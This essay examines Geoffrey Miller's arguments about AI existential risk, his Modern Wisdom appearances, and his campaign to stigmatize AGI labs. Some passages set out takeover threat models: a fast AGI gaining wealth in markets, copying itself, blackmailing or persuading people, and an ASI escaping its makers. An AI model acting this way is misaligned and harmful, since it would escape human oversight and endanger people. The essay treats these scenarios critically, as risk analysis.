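# Geoffrey Miller and Chris Williamson on AI risk and activism

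## Who are Williamson and Miller, and when did they discuss AI?

Geoffrey Miller is an American evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico. He argues that building artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans is immoral, and that moral pressure should stop the companies attempting it. Chris Williamson is an English interviewer who hosts Modern Wisdom, a long-form podcast with a large general audience. Miller has been his guest at least twice. In February 2022 they talked mainly about dating, but also about the risk of human extinction. In July 2023 they spent a whole episode on AI. Miller has made the same case in essays, lectures and other people's podcasts, so anyone quoting him to show what Williamson's listeners heard has to check where he said it.

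Williamson started the show in 2018, after appearing on reality television. In Practical Ecommerce's *'Modern Wisdom' Is a Media Sensation*, he said that it covered "pretty much everything", with examples ranging from philosophy and human nature to marketing and fitness. The show had about 400 episodes and 30 million downloads at the time, and roughly the same when Miller first appeared on it. By November 2026, it had passed 1,100 episodes and 4.5 million YouTube subscribers, according to Everything-PR's *Chris Williamson PR*.

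### The terms they use

An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* takes this modern definition from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A collapse from which civilization never recovered would qualify even if millions of people lived through it, but a war that killed hundreds of millions would not if the survivors could rebuild.

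Discussions of AI as an existential risk usually sort systems by how much they can do. Narrow AI performs a limited task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays, and Miller treats it as far less dangerous than more general systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do the full range of human intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field. AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general models.

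Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what humans want or value. This is partly a technical problem, because engineers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. It also requires deciding whose values count, a question to which a psychologist like Miller can clearly contribute. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Miller discussed what alignment researchers should do about religion. Most people hold religious values, so a system aligned with humanity should presumably support them, but those values differ radically between groups.

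### Miller's route to AI risk

Miller is associated with the psychology of sex, but his first much-cited work was in computing. He took a degree in biology and psychology at Columbia in 1987, then did a doctorate in experimental psychology at Stanford. In 1989, while still a graduate student, he published *Designing neural networks using genetic algorithms* with Peter Todd and S. U. Hegde. A neural network is a program made up of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Today's chatbots run on very large ones. A genetic algorithm can determine which units connect to which, a choice someone would otherwise have to make in advance. It does this by simulating evolution. The computer generates a population of candidate designs, scores each on a task, copies the better ones with small mutations and with parts swapped between them, and repeats this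 over many generations.

Miller (2025), in his *Curriculum Vitæ*, reports 1,299 citations for that paper, more than for any other paper he lists. He followed it with simulations of how learning itself evolves. One of these appeared in a 1990 collection that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, helped to edit. From 1992 to 1994, Miller worked in the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems Group at the University of Sussex. There he and Dave Cliff studied pursuit and evasion in simulated robots, with each side evolving against the other. They also worked on measuring progress in such a contest, which is difficult because a pursuer can improve for many generations and still catch no more prey than before if the prey has improved as well.

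In this kind of research, the winning behaviour emerges through selection rather than being written by hand, so the researcher has to work out what evolved and why. That task is at least related to the alignment problem, and the work gives Miller more technical background than most psychologists who comment on AI. But nearly all of it dates from between 1989 and 1997, decades before the large language models that now dominate the field.

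Miller is best known for his work on sexual selection, the evolutionary process in which traits spread because they help their bearers win mates, whether or not they also help them survive. The peacock's tail is the standard example. In his dissertation and then in *The Mating Mind* (2000), Miller applied the idea to the human brain. He argues that language, music, humour and even moral virtues work partly as "fitness indicators", displays demanding enough to be hard to fake, so others can use them to judge a person's condition and genetic quality.

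Miller has also written about virtue signalling, the display of one's moral commitments to other people. The phrase is usually an insult, but he does not use it only as one. In the title of a 2019 article for the online magazine Quillette, he conceded that the habit may annoy us but added that civilization "would be impossible without it". He published a book of essays on the subject the same year. This work is relevant to AI because his later proposal for slowing the labs depends on people caring a great deal about how moral they look to others.

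It also brought him to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. The movement funds and discusses much work on AI risk. Miller spoke on virtue signalling at its EA Global conference in Berkeley in August 2016. He has since taught a seminar on the psychology of effective altruism at New Mexico in 2018, 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2025. The largest class had 25 students, and the most recent had 8. He reaches far more people online, with around 140,000 followers on X. By August 2025, he had also written 39 posts and 705 comments on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

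Miller's first listed talk on existential risk was a November 2016 lecture in Sydney on the dangers of sending messages to extraterrestrials. In October 2017 he spoke on "evolutionary psychology and existential risk from AI" at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. He spoke on existential risk again at an evolutionary psychology conference in Boston in 2019 and at a summer camp of the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen in 2021. Miller was therefore addressing specialists on AI risk more than four years before his first conversation with Williamson, though only the subject of the Berkeley talk is on record, not what he believed at the time.

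Miller now lists the "feasibility" of aligning AGI with human values among his research interests, a word that leaves open whether it can be done at all. He counts 61 papers in refereed journals, but judging by their titles, none is about the danger of AI. He has made his arguments on that subject in forum posts, talks and interviews, which are not peer reviewed, so they are best read as the informed opinion of a scholar from a neighbouring field.

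### Two episodes on record

Podcast directories list two Modern Wisdom episodes with Miller. Williamson released number 432, "An Evolutionary Psychologist's Dating Advice", on 7 February 2022, and it runs for 1 hour 41 minutes. The directory entry for Modern Wisdom's *#650* (2023), "How Dangerous Is The Threat Of AI To Humanity?", dates the episode to 6 July 2023 and lists its length as 80 minutes. Searches found no others, but they may have missed one because the catalogue has more than 1,100 episodes.

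The episodes are seventeen months apart, and Williamson billed Miller quite differently in each. In 2022 he presented Miller as an authority on mating. In the notes to *#650*, he still introduced Miller as a professor of evolutionary psychology but left out dating and listed only questions about AI and the future of civilization.

Miller had been talking about AI to other hosts in the meantime. In *#180* of the podcast Converging Dialogues, he and Bonilla talked for just over two hours about evolution, polyamory, effective altruism and the alignment problem. upcarta's entry for *#180* (2022) dates the episode to 21 November, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became everyday news. Miller's interest in alignment therefore predates the popularity of chatbots, though that popularity may have influenced Williamson's decision to book him again.

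Because these interviews are spread out, it is easy to attribute a quotation to the wrong one. Miller called a rush to superintelligence "frankly evil" in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Williamson has since interviewed other guests about AI, including the technology critic Tristan Harris (StationLM, *#1079*) and the writer Robert Wright (Shortform, *Is AI The Next Stage Of Human Evolution?*, 2026).

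### What they said about existential risk in February 2022

The first conversation was mostly about dating and relationships. Williamson credited Miller with laying the foundation for much of the dating advice of the "manosphere", a loose set of online communities about men, women and sex, and wanted to know how much of it was accurate. The show notes to Modern Wisdom's *#432* (2022) promised material on happier marriages, the game theory of slut-shaming, and hypergamy, the tendency to seek a partner of higher status. The last specific item on the list was "why me and Geoffrey are going to dedicate our lives to existential risk".

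The "me" is Williamson, so he was publicly declaring a commitment of his own as well as reporting Miller's. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant it, because show notes are advertising, and the line could be a serious resolution or an exaggeration of something the two men said at the end of a good talk. The commitment would have been a change of career for Williamson, who hosted a show about almost everything, but Miller had been lecturing on existential risk since 2016 and gave another talk on it that October at a meeting in Tempe, Arizona.

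Two books came up. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argues that reducing existential risk is the fundamental challenge of our time. According to the EA Forum's summary, the title refers to a period of heightened danger that humanity has to get through, which Ord dates from the Trinity test, the first detonation of an atomic bomb. *The Doomsday Machine*, by Daniel Ellsberg, is about the risk of nuclear war in the twentieth century. Ellsberg was an American nuclear war planner but is better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers.

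The wording comes from machine-made extracts of Modern Wisdom's *#432*, on a site that indexes books mentioned on podcasts. One of the two men said that "everybody watching this should go read" Ord's book, and the next extract includes a recommendation to read Ellsberg's too. According to the site's summary, a speaker also said that *The Precipice* drove home the importance of these risks and brought on a crisis about how to prioritize them. Ord's and Ellsberg's books are the last two of the ten in the index. If the index follows the order of the conversation, as its first few timestamps suggest, the subject came up near the end.

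The site credits both recommendations to "the host", but that label is unreliable. The site also has the host discussing "his book" *Spent*, which Miller wrote, and recalling that *The Mating Mind* came out five years later than "I" had meant to publish it. It attributes a remark about assigning a textbook to students to the host too, though Miller is the teacher. The software evidently failed to distinguish the two voices, so either man may have recommended Ord and Ellsberg.

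Both men had already praised Ord's *The Precipice* in public, so their earlier statements do not break the tie. Williamson included it in his list *10 books that changed my life*, which he introduced on 17 August 2021 as the ten most important books he had ever read. Twelve days later, Miller tweeted that it was the book "your great great grandkids will wish you had read". He recommended it again in January 2022, a month before the episode, assigning it as "homework" together with *Don't Look Up*, a film satire about a comet heading for Earth. An undated copy of Williamson's general reading list, in The StoryGraph's *Modern Wisdom Reading List*, puts Ord's book first, and the reader who compiled it notes that Williamson regards the first five as must-reads.

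Williamson and Miller had both read Ord's book and recommended it to their followers before the interview. Their shared enthusiasm for it is the most likely explanation for why a conversation about dating turned to human extinction.

It is less clear whether they discussed AI. The show notes do not mention it, and the one specific danger in the surviving extracts is nuclear war. But they could easily have touched on it, since both admired the book, in which Ord treats AI as one of the dangers that have multiplied since the invention of nuclear weapons, alongside engineered pathogens and climate change. The first conversation in which Miller and Williamson certainly discussed AI was in July 2023.

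## Why does Miller think the AI labs are endangering humanity?

Searches turned up no transcript of the July 2023 episode, *How Dangerous Is The Threat Of AI To Humanity?*, so the main written guide to it is Williamson's promotional notes. He promised listeners the key risks from AI, the "3 biggest existential risks" for the future of civilization, and discussion of whether large language models could become conscious simply by growing more powerful and whether making an AGI would be like creating a god or a demon. He didn't include any of Miller's answers.

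Miller gave Spencer Greenberg a long interview at about the same time. Greenberg's *Is evolutionary psychology just a bunch of "just so" stories?* (2023), an episode of Clearer Thinking, came out on 14 September but was recorded earlier. In it, Miller says that OpenAI had promised more money and computing power for alignment "within the last 24 hours", and he mentions the company's four-year target for solving the problem. OpenAI announced that programme on 5 July 2023, the day before Williamson released his episode. The two conversations therefore probably took place within weeks of each other, and Miller's views are unlikely to have changed much in between. Williamson's notes describe AI as able to process information thousands of times faster than people, and Miller also used speed to explain to Greenberg how an AI could do serious harm. This similarity is only a hint about what he told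 Williamson.

Miller came closest to answering the god-or-demon question two years later, in July 2025, when he told Shapira that the best realistic outcome would resemble the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent Minds run a rich and happy civilization and humans live in it more or less as pets. At the other extreme, an unaligned ASI would exterminate humanity and then send self-replicating probes across the galaxy, which would be disastrous for any other species living there. Miller's argument depends little on whether AI is conscious, because a system's actions could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

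### Whose values?

Miller's argument starts from the observation, in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), that people are not aligned with one another at any level above the individual. He concluded that it would be very hard to align an AI with "humans in general". He presented this as a possibly naive question and thought there was at least a 70% chance that someone had already considered it exhaustively.

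Religion is his main example. Miller told Greenberg that about 80% of people take part in organized religion, while 80 or 90% of AI researchers are atheists, often with some contempt for religious values. These are rough spoken estimates, but his argument depends only on the gap being large. When Greenberg asked how anyone could build in religious values without building in a particular religion, Miller did not think it could be done. He expects Muslims to want an AI fully aligned with Islam and evangelicals to want one aligned with Christian doctrine, and he thinks a vaguely spiritual compromise would satisfy neither group. He expects the same problem in politics, since neither conservatives nor progressives will put up with an AI that holds the other side's values.

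With everyday products, each group can simply use its own assistant. But if a single ASI is powerful enough to shape everyone's world, somebody has to decide what it should do when the groups disagree.

Taking a vote does not always settle the matter. Suppose, to use the author's example rather than one of Miller's, that an AI has to choose how state schools teach religion. Under policy A they teach the majority faith, under B all faiths, and under C none. Of three groups of equal size, the first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. The AI compares the policies two at a time.

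| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

Every policy loses to one of the others, so "do what the majority prefers" gives the AI no consistent instruction. The order of the votes decides the outcome, so whoever programs that order chooses the policy. If the AI compares A with B first and then puts the winner against C, it ends up with C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

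This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. It arises only with certain patterns of preference, and a designer could avoid it by asking how strongly each group feels or by giving one group a veto. But either rule favours somebody, so the designer still makes a moral choice for other people.

A commenter on Miller's 2022 essay suggested that fully solving AI safety would require solving conflict between all beings, and Miller replied that this was "exactly my worry". He argued that evolution will keep producing conflicting interests as long as living things are free to reproduce and compete for finite resources. He may well be right, but ending all conflict is a very demanding standard for safety. Courts and traffic laws make people much safer without ending conflict.

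### Can anyone make an AI hold the right goal?

Researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing the right goal to give a system. Inner alignment is making sure that the trained system pursues that goal, and not another that produced similar behaviour during training. The points so far about religion and politics concern outer alignment, and Shapira at first assumed that Miller was worried only about that, but Miller corrected him. Miller's hunch, which he said he could not prove, is that both problems are unsolvable in principle, because neither is defined well enough to have a solution. Shapira thinks both are solvable but very hard.

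Miller's evidence comes mostly from evolution. Genes become more common when they build bodies that survive and reproduce. They do this by building nervous systems with goals of their own, such as hunger and lust, and it took tens or hundreds of millions of years for those goals to serve reproduction reliably. Even now, brains often pursue things that no longer lead to survival or children, which evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. Since evolution took that long, Miller sees no reason to think that engineers will manage the equivalent with an ASI in a few years.

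The analogy is a reasonable warning about speed, but it does not support the claim that the problem is "unsolvable in principle". Evolution has no foresight and produces results only once a generation, whereas engineers can inspect a system and retrain it within days. And by Miller's own account, evolution eventually got nervous systems to work well enough. He also told Shapira that if our descendants decide in a hundred or a thousand years that they know how to control an ASI, he would trust their judgement. He seems to think the problem is extremely hard, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

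Miller said that well-meaning developers might try to give the ASI the liberal values of the San Francisco Bay Area without fully understanding those values or being able to state them consistently. In resolving the contradictions, the ASI might adopt a goal its developers never intended and pursue it at humanity's expense. Miller admitted that this was "a very vague concern". He did not say which contradiction would lead to disaster, or why a system clever enough to find it would not also notice that nobody wanted the result.

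Miller doubts that a superintelligent system could solve alignment for us, because much of what humans know about living together is not written down as theory. Political and economic institutions have developed over centuries to manage conflicts between families, sexes and religions, and they work even though few people could explain why. He argues that to learn what makes them work, the system would have to experiment on whole societies rather than just observe them, for instance by assigning one group to communism and another to polyamory. In his view, anyone who let it do so would have created a totalitarian ruler.

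This is one of Miller's more original arguments, and it draws on his own field. But social scientists already learn a good deal about causes without such experiments, for example by comparing places that adopted a policy at different times. An ASI would by definition be better at this. Miller's argument is a good reason not to put an ASI in charge of society while it learns, but it does little to show that an ASI could never learn.

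### How a misaligned system could do harm

When Greenberg asked why one badly aligned AI could end civilization, Miller described an AGI that is only about as capable as a clever human but far faster. He compared its advantage in financial markets to that of a superhero who moves a thousand times faster than an equally skilled opponent, and said it could quickly become rich enough to cause economic chaos without a robot body. Greenberg added that software can copy itself, so one hostile system could soon become billions.

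Both points make it plausible that such a system could gain a great deal of power. They are less persuasive about extinction, since crashing a stock market is far less destructive than killing everyone. In the later interview, Miller said he could not predict the details, because humans cannot foresee everything a cleverer mind might try. He expects an ASI to act partly through people, by paying, blackmailing or persuading them. An AI might also improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed humans, a process known as "foom". Miller regards that as the most dangerous possibility but not a necessary one. He expects self-improvement to come from better hardware, training data or training methods, and thinks people are often wrong to picture a program rewriting its own code.

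Miller puts the chance of doom at 50%. He thinks it could be as low as 5% this century if people respond sensibly, or as high as 80% if they are "really stupid". The 50% figure summarises his judgement and is not derived from anything.

### What people would lose with their jobs

Some of the harm Miller fears does not depend on alignment failing. AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still put most people out of work. In an interview with the writer Art Keller, evidently from 2023, Miller said that the loss of jobs would bring a mass loss of self-esteem, meaning, and sexual and social attraction in relationships. Keller's *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II* records him as saying that the disruption of the late 1960s would look trivial by comparison.

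The remark about attraction fits his work on fitness indicators, since a machine that produces better art and jokes on demand makes a person's displays less impressive. Miller's daughter is a professional painter, and he said that she and everyone she went to art school with were terrified of AI. Collectors buy paintings partly as investments, so doubts about what human art will be worth could wreck the market long before machines paint better than people. He worries that humans would stop taking pride in their minds and instead take pride in being physically better than robots at certain jobs, which he called the mindset of a medieval serf.

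Miller does not think that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would solve this. He expects some people to be content with it, but ambitious people to become activists or rebels. He stressed to Shapira that earning a living gives a family some independence from the state. He argued that a family that gets its food and housing from an AI-run state has nothing to bargain with, and that the state might eventually ask why it should keep so many people.

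This part of Miller's case depends on fewer assumptions than the rest, since it requires only capable, cheap AI. But it is a forecast about psychology, and Miller offered no data for it in either interview. Retired people and those with inherited money also live without wages, and many of them seem to find meaning and company. A whole society without work might be different because no one could get status from a job, although being jobless would no longer lower anyone's status.

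### Why "evil"?

Miller condemns the AI industry in harsher moral terms than most academic critics do. In 2023 he told Greenberg that if OpenAI was still trying to build AGI as fast as possible, that was "reckless and dangerous and evil and stupid". He made his "frankly evil" remark to Shapira in 2025.

Miller thinks the labs are gambling with other people's lives out of greed, hubris and a desire for short-term profit. He does not accuse them of wanting to kill anyone, though people usually call an act evil only when someone intends the harm. Much of his anger comes from the number of lives at stake. Even a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, and no regulator would license a drug or a power station with that level of risk.

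He also denies that the labs have a good excuse. Some people in the industry argue that AGI could cure ageing, so every year of delay means more deaths. Miller has been involved in longevity work and would like to meet his great-great-grandchildren, but he thinks the money should go directly into biomedical research. Clinical trials take years however clever the designer is. He accuses the industry of an "end run around public sentiment", meaning that it is taking a risk for everybody because the public has not agreed to fund longevity research on that scale. He sees no hurry and would accept a long pause.

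The labs' own warnings make Miller's charge more serious. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that company leaders gave the same warnings about extinction before they had AI companies, so they cannot have invented them to sell products. If Alexander is right, the leaders are sincere, but they went ahead knowing the danger. They could reply that somebody was going to build AGI and that a cautious company was better than a careless one. Whether that excuses them depends on whether rivals, including those in China, would have gone ahead anyway.

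Miller accuses people who help build ASI of endangering humanity, but he does not extend the charge to those who work on narrow AI. He calls himself "quite pro narrow AI" and praises Google Maps. He would like narrow systems to help discover drugs, track viruses and work out whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. In medicine, he guesses that they could deliver 80% of the benefits of AGI with less than 1% of the risk.

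The middle of that scale is less clear than the ends. Greenberg described ChatGPT as neither completely narrow nor fully general, and that is the kind of system the labs sell. The same model can help a biologist read papers and serve as a step towards AGI. Miller's remarks about OpenAI suggest that he judges a company largely by its goal. That test works when a company announces that it is aiming for AGI, but a company with the same goal could pass by not announcing it.

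### Does extinction follow from disagreement?

Greenberg suggested that Miller might be confusing the problem of getting an AI to reflect human values with the problem of stopping it from ending civilization. Miller agreed that the two look very different in the abstract but said there was a large grey area between them. Some environmental activists believe that the Earth would be better off without people, and some religious extremists think that nothing matters except saving souls for the afterlife. An AI that adopted either view could be catastrophic.

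This shows that some human values would be dangerous in a powerful machine, but not that disagreement itself leads to extinction. Suppose the three groups in the example had a fourth option, D, in which everybody dies. All three would rank it last, so the AI would have a consistent instruction to avoid D, even though it still had no consistent way to choose among A, B and C. A few people might want D, but a safe system does not have to serve every value or settle every disagreement. Google Maps, for example, gives directions to both believers and atheists without resolving their disagreements about religion. A safe AI could refuse to kill, accept correction and leave decisions about teaching religion to parliaments.

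So the danger of extinction rests mainly on inner alignment, which is whether engineers can make a very capable system keep even to that minimal instruction. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed about everything, including religion. Shapira made a similar point when he said that the first ASI would escape its makers before it mattered whose values they had tried to give it. Miller has said much less about this problem than about conflicting values, offering only a hunch and an analogy with evolution.

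Miller's two main fears are that a doomsday cult could use an ASI, which would require alignment to work well enough for the ASI to obey the cult, and that an ASI could escape human control, which would require alignment to fail. He can consistently fear both, since nobody knows which will happen, but neither fear covers the outcome the labs hope for, an aligned ASI controlled by decent people. Miller argues that decent people would not keep control for long, because anyone can be bribed, blackmailed or pressured, and others will try harder the more powerful the system is. He told Greenberg that Microsoft's investment had already turned OpenAI from an idealistic nonprofit into something close to an arm of Microsoft.

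### Pinker against Alexander

The best-known sceptic in Miller's discipline is the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who has mentored him and written him letters of recommendation. Miller told Shapira that Pinker was "woefully misguided about AI risk" and seemed not to have read much of the literature. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that discussions of AI extinction were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology" and other real knowledge, and that they stacked one dubious assumption on another.

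Pinker returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after Alexander challenged him to a public debate. He declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he granted that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. His main psychological objection, which Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), is that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in October that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the word means, and that nobody has shown why progress should stop just short of human level. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2022 and 2023 that the models would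 get much better. Since then they have gone from being unable to add one trophy and two trophies to solving Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. He added that cognitive abilities tend to rise together in rats, primates and people, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at sonnets and political forecasting. Pinker answered in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. He dismissed Alexander's odds of extinction, which run from one in five to one in three, as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins's satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, 2026). Four days later, he discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power on Michael Shermer's podcast, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

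Alexander clearly has the stronger argument about capability, because AI has progressed in ways Pinker doubted it would. But a more capable system does not necessarily have the goal of harming people, and better test scores cannot show whether it does. Miller partly avoids this objection because he thinks humans might give AI that goal. Pinker's remark about moods applies as much to Miller's 50% estimate as to Alexander's figures. However, many people who work on AI are concerned about extinction. In a 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10% or higher. This makes the danger hard to dismiss as one psychologist's mood, though it does not confirm Miller's much higher estimate.

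Pinker, who disagrees with Miller, says that any intelligence has to learn by experiment. Miller relies on the same idea when he argues that an ASI could not quickly cure ageing or work out how societies function. If slow experiments limit the good an ASI can do, they should also limit the harm, and Miller does not explain why they would not. He could fairly answer that destruction usually takes less knowledge, because it is easier to build a weapon that kills people than to develop a treatment for ageing that keeps them healthy for decades.

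## Would moral stigma slow the AI labs?

Miller wants to counter the AI labs by making it shameful to build AGI. On 31 May 2023, five weeks before Williamson released the AI episode, Miller posted *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* on the EA Forum. He wrote it for a contest in which Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, asked how likely AGI was by 2043. He presented it as a forecast and took no position on whether a backlash would be good. In a later comment he said he would probably end up recommending one, and by 2025 he was campaigning for one.

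Miller says the date of AGI depends on how hard the technical problems are and on how much talent, money, hardware and data people devote to them. Forecasters argue about the difficulty and mostly assume that the resources will keep growing. Miller thinks that assumption is a mistake, because people supply the resources, and people pull out of things that disgust them. In what he calls moral stigmatization, the public treats an activity and those who do it as shameful, and withdraws status, labour, money and tolerance.

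A backlash could delay AGI even if it didn't stop any of the labs. Suppose AGI needed a thousand times the computing power the labs have now, and nothing else counted. If their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would get there in about seven and a half years. At 1.5-fold a year, it would take seventeen.

Miller expected narrow AI to provoke the anger. He thought job losses would produce a backlash within 5 to 20 years, and that unemployed lawyers, accountants and programmers would have the education and free time to organize. He also expected outrage over erotic chatbots that imitate a neighbour or an ex-lover, and over drones or hacked cars that let someone kill from a distance. Science fiction since *Frankenstein* has prepared the public to think the worst of AI. One reader objected that the argument about sex would also have predicted bans on the internet and video games. The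 objection is fair, because people often keep using a technology they disapprove of.

### How shame would reach the labs

Miller describes the effect of stigma on recruitment most vividly. He imagines parents disowning people who work on AI, spouses divorcing them and landlords refusing to rent to them. That is hard to picture on a large scale, but a milder version could still deter people. AI researchers are used to admiration and have little experience of being hated, and they could find well-paid work in cybersecurity or gaming.

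Stigma would probably drive out the most conscientious people first, because shame works best on those who care what others think of their morals. Miller observes that stigmatized academic fields end up with thick-skinned, disagreeable researchers. A lab staffed that way might be slower but also less careful.

High pay also makes shame less effective. Miller complains that the labs offer people hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars a year to ignore their qualms. In his comments on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, he argues that almost anyone would give in to such temptation, and that it was naive to expect better of Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic. If he is right, disapproval has to be very strong to outweigh the money. He replies that although activists cannot cancel anyone's salary, they can take away the prestige that comes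 with it.

Investors might withdraw as well. Some already avoid tobacco, gambling and weapons, and Miller expects the stigma to spread from an AI lab to any large company that owns or backs it. As investors sold, the share price would fall until the parent company or a new owner closed the lab. But other people buy the shares that ethical investors sell, and tobacco companies have stayed profitable through decades of public disapproval. Miller grants that contrarians might buy AI shares, though he thinks they could face huge losses if the stigma lasted.

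Miller expects the stigma to spread in the same way among suppliers, from cloud computing firms to banks and caterers. Losing suppliers would hurt a small lab more than it would hurt Google, which runs its own data centres and designs its own chips. Shutting researchers out of journals, which Miller says has held back several academic fields, would hardly hurt companies that already keep much of their best work secret.

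Political tolerance is probably the most important channel. Miller argues that a ban on ASI would need police and soldiers to enforce it against very rich people, which they won't do unless they believe the ban is righteous. Public disgust would also lead people to report colleagues and neighbours who broke it. He imagines the FBI treating AGI research as a leading domestic terrorist threat. Stigma could plausibly support a law, then, but this also shows how unpleasant the policy could become. Miller rejects violence and wants enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt. A sympathetic commenter doubted that anyone could create just the right amount.

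### Do the precedents fit?

Miller says moral stigma played a part in almost every successful movement for moral progress. Slavery is his most encouraging case, because British abolitionists defeated a rich industry with many allies in Parliament. But campaigners founded their main society in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and the act to free slaves in most of the empire came only in 1833, with £20 million in compensation for the owners. Ending slavery in the United States took a civil war. A campaign as long as the British one would be too slow if AGI arrives within ten years, as Miller says many AI leaders expect.

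Chemical weapons fit Miller's claim that disgust and law strengthen each other. The public had seen what gas did in the First World War, and governments banned its use in 1925. But they kept making and storing it for decades, and agreed to a full ban on production only in the 1990s. Miller wants to stop ASI development before any disaster, because humanity might not survive the first one.

Landmines are a worse fit. More than 150 countries joined the 1997 treaty against them, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading labs, and a frightened government may accept the stigma.

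Human cloning, which Miller also mentions, is a closer match because the taboo took hold before anyone had cloned a person. But cloning offered little profit and no obvious military advantage, so governments gave up very little by banning it.

Miller has firsthand experience of the stigma on intelligence research, behaviour genetics and evolutionary psychology. He argues that political opponents slowed these fields by scaring off students and cutting off grants, and he thinks activists could use the same methods on AI for a better purpose. He told Shapira that there are very few jobs for evolutionary psychologists anywhere and that he has taken no federal research money in 30 years. This is good evidence that stigma can shrink an academic field. But those fields relied on universities and public grants, while AI labs sell products to hundreds of millions of people. Behaviour genetics also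 grew again once DNA data became cheap, though many people still dislike it.

Pornography and cybercrime both flourish despite stigma, which is a problem for the theory. When a reader brought up such industries, Miller answered that AI has far more chokepoints. He is right about the most advanced models, which need enormous data centres and rare skills. But it would be much harder to shame everyone who can run or adapt a smaller model.

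### A pause of centuries

Miller wants a global halt to developing AGI and ASI, while narrow AI continues. On the podcast Manifold he spoke of pausing for "just a few centuries". When an EA Forum reader called such a pause extremely unlikely, he conceded that it might be, but said he had mainly wanted people to think on the right timescale. He compares the arrival of superhuman AI to the evolution of multicellular life or human intelligence, changes that usually take hundreds of thousands of years or more, and complains that companies plan by the quarter.

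He gave Shapira the more practical reason that nobody knows whether alignment will take ten years, a hundred or ten thousand, so nobody can responsibly set an end date. He would be happy with another 10,000 years of civilization without ASI, an idea he takes partly from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Critics of an open-ended pause answer that no one may ever be able to prove an AI safe, so a temporary halt would tend to become permanent. They also warn that computing power could build up during a pause, and that if the pause ended suddenly, developers could use it all at once and capabilities might jump almost overnight.

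The usual objection to any pause is that China would carry on. Miller replied to Shapira that "whoever builds ASI first loses", because the ASI would escape its makers whichever country built it. He thinks Chinese leaders are on average more patient than American ones and would see this if someone explained it. Both countries could then stop out of self-interest, and neither would gain by cheating.

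This is correct if both governments are sure that ASI means disaster, but less clear if they see disaster as only a serious risk. Suppose a government values the present situation at 10, extinction at 0 and sole control of a safe ASI at 20. If it puts the chance of disaster at 90%, building is worth 2, so it should stop. At 20%, building is worth 16, so it has a reason to cheat even if its rival has stopped. The two options are equal at 50%, the estimate Miller gave in the same interview. These numbers are invented, and a government that cared more about survival would stop at lower odds of disaster. But Miller's argument depends on leaders being at least as worried as he is, and on each side trusting that the other is worried.

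### Miller among the national conservatives

Miller tried to spread that worry on the American right in September 2025, at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. He later published his speech in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He said that most AI safety campaigners lean left and were ignoring potential allies in the party that controlled the government.

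Miller told the audience that ASI would be ruinous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent little time on extinction, because he had found that many people dismiss it as remote, and concentrated on what would happen if the industry's plans worked. He said that tutors built by the labs would teach children the values of the Bay Area, and that no human partner could compete with an artificial one. He compared ASIs to immigrants who would take every job and never assimilate. He put the chance of doom at "well over 50%", up from the 50% he had given Shapira in July. He called for a worldwide campaign to ostracize ASI developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation", apostates and threats to children.

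Later at the conference, Miller challenged Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and government agencies. Sankar had just compared technology founders to America's Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism, and described people in the industry as globalist, secular and liberal transhumanists who were planning for mass unemployment. The audience seems to have agreed more with Miller. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, got loud applause when he attacked Silicon Valley in his closing speech.

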